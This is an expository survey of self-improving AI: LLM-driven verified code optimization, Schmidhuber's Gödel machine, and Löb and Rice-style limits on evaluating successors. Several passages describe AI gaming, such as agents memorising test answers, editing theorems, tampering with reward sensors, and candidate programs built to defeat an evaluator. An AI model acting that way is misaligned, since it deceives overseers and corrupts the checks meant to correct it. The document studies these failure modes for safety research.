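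Moving code into a function can also change when it runs. Suppose a program returns 0 if b is 0 and a/b otherwise. A refactoring tool might turn this into a call to a new function, `choose(b = 0, 0, a/b)`. Many languages evaluate all the arguments before the call, so the new program divides by zero when b is 0, which the old one avoided. Expanding the call textually would not reveal this error unless the expansion followed the language's rules for evaluating arguments.

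A system may also replace the body of a library function with faster code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable rule for rewriting a whole module. Every function that the module offers to other code must remain equal to its old version, but internal helper functions may change freely. Programs that use the module then need no new proofs.

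### Code that language models rewrite

Systems that use language models to speed up code have mostly relied on tests, which the models can learn to pass without preserving the code's behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one such system had accepted.

*VecTrans* (2025) adds a formal check. It has a language model rewrite code so that a compiler can generate instructions that process several values at once, then tests the result. It also runs the tests on a deliberately wrong version of the function to confirm that they detect the error. Alive2 then compares the original and rewritten code, and the rewrite goes on to performance testing only if Alive2 finds the two equivalent. The check therefore has the same limits as Alive2, which Ye and colleagues report accepted only 38.2% of the test programs for a similar system,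 LLM-Vectorizer.

More recent systems have the language model write the proof as well. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, which uses the proof system Lean. Trivet splits the refinement claim into cases, proves the routine ones automatically, and leaves the rest to the model, which looks for a counterexample at the same time. On 148 LLVM rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It could also prove some rewrites for every integer size at once and some rewrites involving loops without a bound on the number of iterations, neither of which Alive2 can do.

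Lean's small core checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. Trivet also requires that the proof contain no placeholders for missing steps, use only standard axioms, and leave both programs and the theorem unchanged, because a model that could edit the theorem might prove an easier one. Letting a language model judge equivalence is much riskier. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combined a bounded checker with a language model's judgement and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

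Ye and colleagues go further and let coding agents look for new algorithms. The agent receives a function $f$ written in Lean and has to produce a faster function $f'$ with a proof that $f(x) = f'(x)$ for every $x$. The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. In one case, the original function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both "take" and "skip" for each number, which can take exponential time. The agent replaced this with a table of partial results and proved that the answers match. Most gains were smaller, with a median speed-up of about 12%.

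They also tested 17 real applications, which first had to be translated into Lean from C, C++, Go or Rust. The agents produced 92 proved rewrites, and 47 of 51 usage scenarios became faster. The average gain was again about 12%, measured against the Lean translations rather than the original programs. The proofs also start from the translations, which only tests connect to the original software, so the proofs would not catch a translation error.

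*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) notes that a correct rewrite can make a program slower, so a system still has to measure performance after proving equivalence. But the proof makes that measurement harder to exploit. If tests are the only check on correctness, an agent that knows the test inputs can store the right answers for them and return wrong answers for all other inputs. Requiring an equivalence proof rules out those wrong answers, though the agent can still tune the program to run faster on the test inputs.

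### Changes that are meant to alter behaviour

Equivalence checking can certify a refactoring or a speed-up, but a change that gives an agent a new ability should fail the check. A perfect equivalence checker would have rejected the Darwin Gödel Machine's switch from `edit` to `str_replace`, a step towards its best agent.

Some additions allow a partial proof. Ye and colleagues use the form

$$\forall x,\; P(x) \rightarrow f(x) = g(x),$$

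which requires the old function $f$ and the new function $g$ to agree only on inputs that satisfy a condition $P$. For the file tool's optional line range, $P$ could be "the call gives no line range". A proof would then settle whether old calls still return the same text. It wouldn't show that line ranges help the agent.

A validator also needs a rule for handling the language model inside an agent. Ye and colleagues exclude calls to outside code whose behaviour Lean doesn't define, and a request to a language model is such a call. Necula's definition of equivalence suggests a way around this. He counts two runs as equivalent if they make the same function calls, with the same arguments and memory contents, and return the same results. By analogy, a rewritten scaffold would have to send the same messages to the model and the same commands to the computer, in the same order. A faster file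 reader could meet this standard, but rewording even one sentence of a prompt would violate it, so a proof in favour of the new prompt would have to show that it is useful according to a utility function.

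## The Gödel machine and rewriting only after proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine's software similarly contains a description of itself, which it uses to prove what a rewrite would do.

### The machine and its goal

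The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps, and it may not know $T$ in advance. At each step, the hardware performs one elementary operation on the machine's state $s$, a string of bits that includes the software, $p$. The state of the environment is $Env$. Some of the inputs from the environment count as rewards, and the goal is to maximise

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\right],$$

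which is the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Here $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The machine doesn't have to know $\mu$, only a set of candidates that contains it.

Many tasks fit this form with the right choice of reward. To get a quick answer to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), the designers can give a reward of $1/t$ for a proof or disproof that arrives at time $t$. They can also replace the formula, for example with one based on worst-case reward. The formula above already accounts for time spent on computation, including the search for proofs, because all computation takes time from the machine's single lifetime.

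The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for a program, `switchprog`, that would rewrite the software, along with a proof that running it is worthwhile. When the searcher finds the program and its proof, the machine runs `switchprog`, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both.

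### What the machine can assume

Every proof starts from axioms, which are part of the initial software. They fall into six groups:

| Axioms about | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the state | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump or an overflow |
| Rewards | How rewards and costs add up | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11 |
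| Environment | Which reactions are possible | The environment follows some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty and strings | The usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation | The rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | What was in memory at the first step, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | The formula for $u$ above |

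The initial-state axioms can describe the software that contains them, even though a program can't store a complete copy of itself with room left for anything else. The program can contain a routine that prints the whole program, and Schmidhuber points out that this is enough to reconstruct the initial state when a proof needs it.

### Building a proof

A simple way to find a proof is to list all possible proofs from the shortest up, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The Gödel machine instead searches for "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof if the proof has a regular pattern. Like DreamCoder, the Gödel machine searches over programs, but its programs produce proofs.

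A proof technique may read any part of the machine's memory and may write to a scratch area. It can affect the proof and `switchprog` only through six instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `get-axiom(n)` | Adds the $n$th axiom to the proof |
| `apply-rule(k, m, n)` | Applies the $k$th rule of inference to theorems $m$ and $n$ and adds the result |
| `delete-theorem(m)` | Removes theorem $m$ to free memory |
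| `set-switchprog(m, n)` | Copies bits $m$ to $n$ of the scratch area into `switchprog` |
| `state2theorem(m, n)` | Adds the current contents of bits $m$ to $n$ of memory as a theorem, with a time label |
| `check()` | Tests whether the last theorem justifies running `switchprog`, and runs it if so |

With these instructions, a proof technique can add only axioms, results of valid rules, and observations of memory to the proof. If it calls a rule that doesn't apply, the machine stops it. A badly written technique can therefore waste time, but it can't derive a false theorem from true axioms, and the machine needs no separate proof checker.

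Memory can change while the machine reads it. The pointer to the next instruction, for example, changes many times while the reading routine runs. `state2theorem` therefore first checks that the requested bits won't change during the read, and only then adds a statement such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". Such observations are useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

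### Rewriting now or searching on

The `check()` instruction looks for a theorem of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big].$$

Both sides describe the machine at a time $t_1$ in the near future, and they differ in a single bit, which determines whether the machine runs `switchprog` (1) or keeps its present software (0). If the last line of the proof has this form and $t_1$ has not yet arrived, `check()` sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and transfers control to `switchprog`. The machine has no other way to set the bit or to start `switchprog`.

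The right-hand side can be large even when the present solver earns nothing, because the present software includes the proof searcher, which might soon find something better. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left. Its environment gives a reward of 1 for each press of a lever, each press takes one step, and the present solver is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. (Schmidhuber uses a similar lever, without the numbers.) The searcher has found program A, which takes 10 steps to install and then presses the lever until the end, earning 990. Program B would do the same after only 2 steps. If the searcher would find B and its proof after $k$ more steps, waiting earns $998 - k$. For $k = 100$ this is 898, which is less than 990, so the target theorem for A is true. For $k = 5$ it is 993, so the theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

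This is essentially the proof of the **Global Optimality Theorem**. It holds for any utility function that the designers can formalise, provided the axioms are consistent. If the machine executes a rewrite after proving its target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another rewrite later. A system that accepts the first improvement it finds can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would help. The Gödel machine avoids this because a rewrite has to be better than everything the searcher would otherwise go on to find, not just better than the present solver.

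In this theorem, "globally optimal" means optimal only relative to what this particular searcher would find in the time left, so a poor searcher makes the standard easier to meet. With $k = 100$, the machine installs A even though B exists and would earn more if it were available at once.

The theorem also covers later rewrites. Utility is a sum over the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that a change is useful already accounts for every further change it leads to. According to Schmidhuber, this prevents the second or third rewrite from being destructive. It is also why he needs no second system to supervise the searcher, or a third to supervise the second.

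Some rewrites are much easier to justify than program A, which permanently stops searching. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and leaves the rest unchanged, the searcher can still find better programs, and will find them sooner. Schmidhuber notes that the machine then doesn't have to calculate either utility, only show that the gain outweighs the short time needed to make the change.

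He also gives a relaxed target theorem with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which allows any rewrite that provably doesn't make things worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that it should adopt a plan to leave now and work out the details on the way.

### A search with the best order of growth

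The initial searcher assigns each proof technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer techniques, and then works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs each technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps and then clears the scratch area. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and the most probable techniques get the largest share of the time.

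Suppose there are two possible instructions, so that a technique of ten instructions has a probability of 1/1,024, and that this technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof. It gets only 512 steps in phase 19, but gets 1,024 in phase 20 and succeeds. All the phases through phase 20 take at most about 2.1 million steps in total, roughly 2,100 times as many as running the right technique straight away.

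Schmidhuber proves that this search has an optimal order of complexity. If the best technique needs $f(k)$ steps for a problem of difficulty $k$, the search needs at most a constant times $f(k)$. The constant is about $1/P(w)$ and doesn't depend on $k$, so $O()$ notation leaves it out. But it can be enormous. With 50 possible instructions and a technique of 100 instructions, $1/P(w)$ is about $10^{170}$, so no computer could ever finish the search.

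Schmidhuber makes the same criticism of earlier universal methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter, whose hidden slowdowns he says are typically far more than $10^{1000}$. Their search procedures are fixed, so they can never remove the slowdown, whereas a Gödel machine may prove that a faster searcher is useful and install it. In practice, however, the slow searcher has to find the first such proof. In *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), an outlook on the next 25 years of AI, he concedes that theoretically optimal methods don't yet give practical problem solvers because their initial overhead may be large. The 2006 version of the Gödel machine paper ends with the question of which useful theorems to supply as extra axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

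### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem is valid, but a designer can rely on it only if the axioms are consistent and true of the actual hardware and environment, and the utility function expresses what the designer wants. The machine must also be able to find a proof within its lifetime.

If the axioms are inconsistent, the machine could prove the target theorem for any `switchprog`, including one that erases the solver, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. The danger is greatest where the machine reasons about its own future proofs, since incompleteness and Löb's theorem strictly limit such reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that a careless design may approve obviously bad changes or be unable to approve obviously good ones.

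Axioms can also be consistent but wrong about the world. Suppose the axioms for the lever imply that it pays forever, but it stops after 100 presses. The proof for program A is then formally correct, but the machine earns 100 instead of 990. It may also be unable to recover. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, where the best policy is to repeat one simple action. After that, no part of the machine could use the evidence that the lever had stopped paying.

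Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by putting it into the axioms. The environment axioms can allow a wide range of possible environments, and the hardware axioms can include the probability of errors, which he calls perhaps the most realistic approach because all physical hardware sometimes fails. A theorem about future behaviour then holds only with a certain probability. This helps, but the probabilities are themselves assumptions. There also seems to be a trade-off, because axioms that allow almost any environment are more likely to be true but support few firm conclusions about which rewrite is better.

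The designer chooses the utility function, and the proof can't correct a bad choice. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber caution in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011) that a badly chosen utility function will lead a Gödel machine towards a "poor" program. The guarantee arguably makes this problem worse, since the machine will optimise a mistaken goal as thoroughly as a correct one. Schmidhuber also mentions that a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might spend ten of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it, if it could prove that this would increase its reward. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the utility function penalises taking those resources.

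Even with good axioms and a good utility function, the machine may never find a proof. Schmidhuber shows that some combinations of environment and utility function make every target theorem unprovable. He replies that a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events, so the general impossibility results matter less than they seem to. He adds that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This second point is weak, because programmers improve software all the time without proving that it is better, usually by testing it.

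Automated proving has improved a great deal since 2006, as Trivet's proofs about compiler rewrites show. But a Gödel machine's target theorem also has to cover the environment, the rest of the machine's lifetime and the future output of its searcher. For most useful agents, writing true axioms about these is probably now a bigger obstacle than searching for proofs.

If the machine finds no proof, it keeps running its original solver and loses only the fixed share of its time that it spends on the search. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest a share of 50%, which a computer twice as fast would offset.

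### Could it adopt a bogus utility function?

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including its utility function. Schmidhuber argues that it cannot replace a demanding utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the present function.

In the lever example, suppose a candidate rewrite installs a new utility function that awards a million points per step, and then does nothing for the remaining 1,000 steps. The new function gives this plan a billion points, but the present function counts lever presses and gives it zero, against 990 for program A, so no proof in favour of the rewrite exists. A change of utility function could still pass if, for example, the new function led to the same decisions but took less time to compute.

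Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built this rule into the notation of their later design. They distinguish the evaluating state $\bar{s}$, the machine as it is now, from the evaluated state $s$, the machine as it might become. The utility and reward functions always come from $\bar{s}$. If they came from $s$, the machine could rewrite its utility function arbitrarily, and the optimality result would fail.

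This is a convincing answer to the question as posed, but a machine can also collect unearned reward without changing its utility function. In the axiom from the table, total reward rises by 3 whenever a two-bit input is 11, which the designers presumably meant as a signal that the machine had done something useful. If the machine could prove that it can tamper with a sensor so that the input always reads 11, tampering would satisfy the target theorem, because the present utility function counts inputs and not useful work. The proof requirement would not prevent this objective hacking.

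In the same volume, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring pose a related problem they call the "Simpleton Gambit". A trusted scientist offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted only happiness would have to accept if it could prove that the operation works.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote in 2011 that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had fully implemented a Gödel machine before. They were trying to build one and had run into difficulties with the original specification. It defines utility as a sum over future time steps, which is awkward to program, and it doesn't make clear how the state encodes the model of the environment or the reward function. The target theorem also compares two values of a bit without mentioning the program that the bit triggers.

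Their solution uses continuations, a standard concept in programming languages. A continuation is an explicit representation of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C or D depending on the result of B". The utility function now takes a state and a continuation. It adds the expected reward in that state to the expected utility of whatever state and continuation come next, and it stops when nothing is left to run. The target theorem becomes

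$$u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{scheduler}\}\big),$$

where the scheduler is the routine that divides time between the solver and the searcher. This compares the same two options as before, but it now names the program that would run in each case.

The new form also suggests a more practical way to search. The machine can generate a candidate rewrite, for example with optimising-compiler techniques, then run a copy of its state with and without the rewrite until it can show which is better. If time runs out, it tries another candidate. It can also still use the older method of deriving theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, or combine the two.

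Steunebrink described the state of the work two years later in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He had built Sleight, a programming system that lets running code inspect and change its own source code, variables and list of pending function calls. Sleight splits its work into very small blocks and can be interrupted between any two of them, which gives a program about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself on an ordinary desktop computer. A process in Sleight can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine that runs it. Steunebrink thought the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved.

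The parts concerned with proof were much less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes code, which correspond to the hardware axioms, in a form that a program running on Sleight could use. He named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they normally reason about something static, and here the subject would be a running program that contains the prover itself. The interview mentions no rewrite that the system had proved useful and carried out.

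Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for the results. He expected people would have to test and correct a growing system, as they do with children, and he was working on a different architecture designed for this. He warned that a machine that modifies itself in place may be unable to undo the changes. Modifying a copy avoids this danger, but people may then be unable to stop a flawed and powerful successor.

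In his outlook, Schmidhuber asked whether practical variants of the Gödel machine would set off runaway self-improvement around 2031. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement program for language models and claims that the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee carries over to it. To match the two designs, the paper replaces the program's evaluator and the component that modifies the program, and adds an axiom system and a utility function as read-only data. Even if the guarantee carries over, the designer still has to supply true axioms and the right utility function.

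## What a machine can and cannot prove about its own successor

Even with true axioms and a well-chosen utility function, a Gödel machine would be limited in what it could prove about a rewritten version of itself. The limits have different causes and remedies, though discussions of self-improving AI often conflate them. Because of incompleteness, some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding what programs do. Löb's theorem makes it hard for a machine to establish that a successor using the same axioms will prove only true statements. A candidate program that can predict its evaluator's decision and act on that prediction creates a further difficulty.

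### Useful rewrites that have no proof

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, including the statement that the axioms are consistent.

A machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove the new program is better may miss a useful rewrite. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The machine's present program searches through all proofs from the machine's axioms and outputs 1 if it finds a contradiction. A proposed replacement outputs 1 immediately. If the axioms are consistent, the present program searches forever and scores 0, so the replacement is better. But to prove this, the machine would have to prove its axioms consistent, which it can't do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it keeps the present program.

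*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) uses this score to show that any evaluator requiring proof misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list all the provable improvements by going through the possible proofs one by one, but no computer can list all the true ones, because that would mean recognising every program that never outputs 1. If the evaluator missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would produce that impossible list.

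Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem allows any rewrite that provably doesn't make things worse. It would allow the rewrite in the example, since no program can score above 1, but it doesn't help in general. If the score counts solved tasks, the machine needs an upper limit on the old program's score, which can again require proving that some computation never finishes.

Incompleteness can make the machine miss a good rewrite, but it never causes the machine to accept a bad one. Few of the changes programmers make every day seem to depend on unprovable statements.

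### Judging every program or proving one

Rice's theorem (1953) states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

No test can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever write outside its project folder. If such a test existed, we could take any program that has no access to files and build an agent that runs the program and then writes to another folder. This agent would write outside its project folder exactly when the program stops, so we could use the test to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

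People can still prove a great deal about particular programs, as CompCert and Trivet show. An evaluator that treats a timeout as a rejection loses some good candidates, but it doesn't have to decide every case.

Another option is to use a language too weak to express every computation. In the toy library of `increment`, `double` and `square`, every chain of functions is a polynomial, so a checker can decide whether two chains are equivalent by expanding them and comparing coefficients. A system that edits its own Python code has no such restriction.

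### Why trusting a successor's proofs leads to contradiction

Löb's theorem applies to a machine that evaluates a successor for approval in advance. Suppose the machine acts only after proving, in a formal theory $S$, that the action is good. Its proposed successor uses the same theory and rule but searches faster.

A machine can't work out everything its successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) turns this into a requirement called the Vingean principle. Under this principle, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust*, a useful result has to establish trust from general properties of the successor, without predicting its actions. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

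The machine knows that the successor will act only on statements that $S$ proves. To approve it, the machine therefore seems to need the general principle that whatever $S$ proves is true. Writing $\Box A$ for "$S$ proves $A$", it needs

$$\Box A \to A$$

for every statement $A$ on which the successor might act. Löb's theorem states that if $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$, then $S$ also proves $A$. A theory that proved this principle for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

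The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and means "if $S$ proves this sentence, then $A$". Gödel's methods allow such a sentence in any theory that contains arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the argument in a form close to this one:

| Step | What $S$ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $L \to (\Box L \to A)$ | This is half of the definition of $L$ |
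| 2 | $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to A)$ | $S$ can verify its own proof of step 1, and whatever follows from provable statements is provable |
| 3 | $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box A)$ | The same rule, applied to the right-hand side of step 2 |
| 4 | $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$ | If a proof of $L$ exists, $S$ can verify it |
| 5 | $\Box L \to \Box A$ | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | $\Box L \to A$ | Step 5 and the trust principle $\Box A \to A$ |
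| 7 | $L$ | Step 6 is the other half of the definition of $L$ |
| 8 | $\Box L$ | $S$ can verify the proof of $L$ that it has just completed |
| 9 | $A$ | Steps 6 and 8 |

The argument holds for any statement $A$. If $A$ is "erasing the disk raises utility", a machine with the general trust principle would have a proof that it should erase the disk.

The theorem doesn't prevent the machine from using proofs it has seen. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. If the assistant only reports that it has proved $A$, the machine can't conclude that $A$ is true, even though it knows the assistant reasons correctly within $S$. It has to get the proof and check it line by line.

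Weaver shows that it isn't enough for the designers to let the machine act on "$S$ proves $A$" whenever it may act on $A$. The machine might prove "$A$ is true or $S$ proves $A$" without proving either half, and this rule would let it act on either half but not on the combined statement.

### Ways around Löb's theorem and what they cost

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. A machine can consistently trust ordinary arithmetic if it uses a stronger theory that includes the trust principle for arithmetic. A third theory can include the trust principle for the second, and so on. A machine that starts ten levels above arithmetic can approve a chain of ten successors, but each can prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

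Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted chains of agents whose deductive power doesn't keep shrinking. They called the problem "tiling" because the desired property should repeat from one agent to the next like tiles on a floor. According to Weaver, they gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless the problem itself changes.

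An agent can also trust its later versions too easily. It can then put off an important task forever, because each version reasons that a later one will do it. In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and offer only partial solutions to it and to the Löbian obstacle.

Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. His formal system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no axiom that assertible statements are true, so the argument in the table fails at step 6. He then adds a rule that if $A$ permits an action, so does "$A$ is assertible". This rule solves both the assistant's problem and the problem with "$A$ is true or $S$ proves $A$".

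One drawback of the proposal is that the logic can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. Another is that the machine acts on statements that it can't convert into plain claims of truth. The starting axioms must also be true, not just consistent. Weaver gives an example of a consistent theory with a false axiom that leads his system to prove that "0 = 1" is assertible. His rule for action could then permit the machine to act on a falsehood.

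A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve than one that reports to the machine. Weaver requires the first agent to prove that success is assertible to some level $\kappa_1$ ("assertible that it is assertible that...", repeated $\kappa_1$ times), the next agent to a level $\kappa_2$ that is one lower, and so on. If these levels were ordinary whole numbers, they would eventually reach zero, so Weaver leaves them as symbols without definite values. This keeps the system consistent but makes it hard to say what any one agent has established. He also mentions the simpler option of letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

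Ahrenbach, in a preprint about logics of knowledge and belief, instead gives up step 4. In these logics, the step corresponds to "positive introspection", the principle that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop this principle but keep the assumptions that knowledge is true and that beliefs don't contradict each other. The drawback is that an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it.

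That may be a realistic description of people, but it doesn't seem to help a machine that relies on formal proofs. For provability in arithmetic, step 4 is a theorem, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. The machine could avoid this step only by using a theory too weak to describe its own proof checker.

Agents could also avoid the problem by reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong gave no positive result about trust, but their paper sketches some for updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

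In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves self-modification, assuming the environment rewards only its outward behaviour and not how it thinks. But the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

A second version decides one situation at a time, which is more realistic. To prove the same result, Demski and colleagues must assume that the agent's separate decisions fit together well. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good" and look for weaker assumptions. The probabilistic approach therefore avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but so far it partly assumes the trust it was meant to explain.

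### How far this affects the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem applies only after the machine has proved a target theorem, so Löb's theorem doesn't contradict it. Löb's theorem does raise the question of whether the machine can complete such a proof when its rewritten version will also prove theorems.

Program A in the lever example stops searching and presses the lever until the end, so there are no later proofs to trust. But after a rewrite that doubles the speed of the proof searcher, the machine will go on acting on new proofs. It may be able to prove that the new searcher will find the same proofs sooner, but if the axioms could prove a false target theorem, finding that proof sooner would also do the damage sooner. To show that the faster searcher is worth having, the machine seems to need a trust principle about its own axioms, which says that a rewrite is useful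 if they prove its target theorem.

The machine might still find a special argument for a particular rewrite, for example by predicting exactly what the faster searcher will do. But the obstacle appears greatest for rewrites that improve the machine's ability to improve itself, which were the main reason for building it.

Opinions differ on how serious this is. Fallenstein and Soares see a strict limit, while Steunebrink sees only a possible obstacle. Schmidhuber relies on a single proof to cover all later rewrites and expects general impossibility results to matter less when the machine's lifetime is limited. Moser and colleagues criticise the Gödel machine because incompleteness must make it miss some improvements, an argument that doesn't involve Löb's theorem.

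A machine with a limited life may still face the problem. Ahrenbach cites a 2016 result by Andrew Critch, who proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

In practice, programmers routinely prove facts about software despite undecidability and Löb's theorem. One reason is that they trust a fixed checker from outside. People rely on Lean, for example, without first requiring a proof of its soundness in Lean itself. A self-modifying system could work the same way if it never changed its checker, but it could not then improve that part of itself.

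### Candidates that do the opposite of what the evaluator expects

Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic evaluator could reliably accept improvements and reject everything else. Their evaluator receives the present program $p$ and a candidate $q$, always stops, and either accepts or rejects $q$. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an evaluator that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

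To show that no evaluator has both properties, they use the score from the earlier example, which is 1 for a program that eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. The present program $p$ outputs 0, and the candidate is:

```
q:  run the evaluator on (p, q)
    if it accepts:  output 0
    if it rejects:  output 1
```

If the evaluator accepts the candidate $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and isn't an improvement, so the evaluator is unsound. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and the evaluator has missed an improvement. The candidate needs a description of its own code to submit to the evaluator, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The construction works for any evaluator that always stops.

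Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem and that their mathematical tools are classical. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the evaluator, which they regard as the formal counterpart of objective hacking.

The argument also extends to an easier task, where the evaluator only has to pick one improvement from a list, if the list contains any. The evaluator may also read the code of the program that generates the list. That program can put one special candidate at the top and fill the rest of the list with copies of $p$. The special candidate outputs 0 if the evaluator picks it and 1 otherwise. The evaluator therefore either returns a program that isn't an improvement or misses the only one available.

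Adding randomness to the evaluator doesn't help. If a random evaluator always stopped and gave the wrong answer with probability at most one third, a computer could simulate all its possible coin flips and take the more likely answer, giving the perfect evaluator that the theorem rules out. Keeping the evaluator secret makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs its code to build a candidate it misjudges. But such a candidate still exists, and a system that sees which proposals succeed can gradually learn to predict the evaluator. The theorems don't cover human reviewers, because a person isn't a computable procedure that always stops with a verdict.

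The impossibility disappears if running time and the number of candidates are limited. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the evaluator considers a fixed number of candidates, with a time limit on generating each one. The evaluator can then run them all and return one that beats $p$, if there is one. A candidate that runs the evaluator inside itself and does the opposite of what it predicts no longer works. The evaluator may run each candidate for the full number of steps, so the candidate can't finish simulating it in time and scores 0.

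Benchmarks with time limits already work roughly like this, so the impossibility theorems alone are no reason to expect such benchmarks to fail. But for agents that interact with an environment, the guarantee requires further assumptions. Moser and colleagues assume a fixed number of rounds, finitely many actions and observations, a limit on computation in each round, and exact, computable probabilities for how the environment reacts. A simulated game may satisfy these assumptions, but the open internet almost certainly doesn't.

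The guarantee also covers only the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
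| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. The evaluator can't detect the loss because its time limit is too short for the slow solutions to finish. This can happen without self-reference or any attempt to deceive. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, but they leave open how quickly losses could build up if a system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

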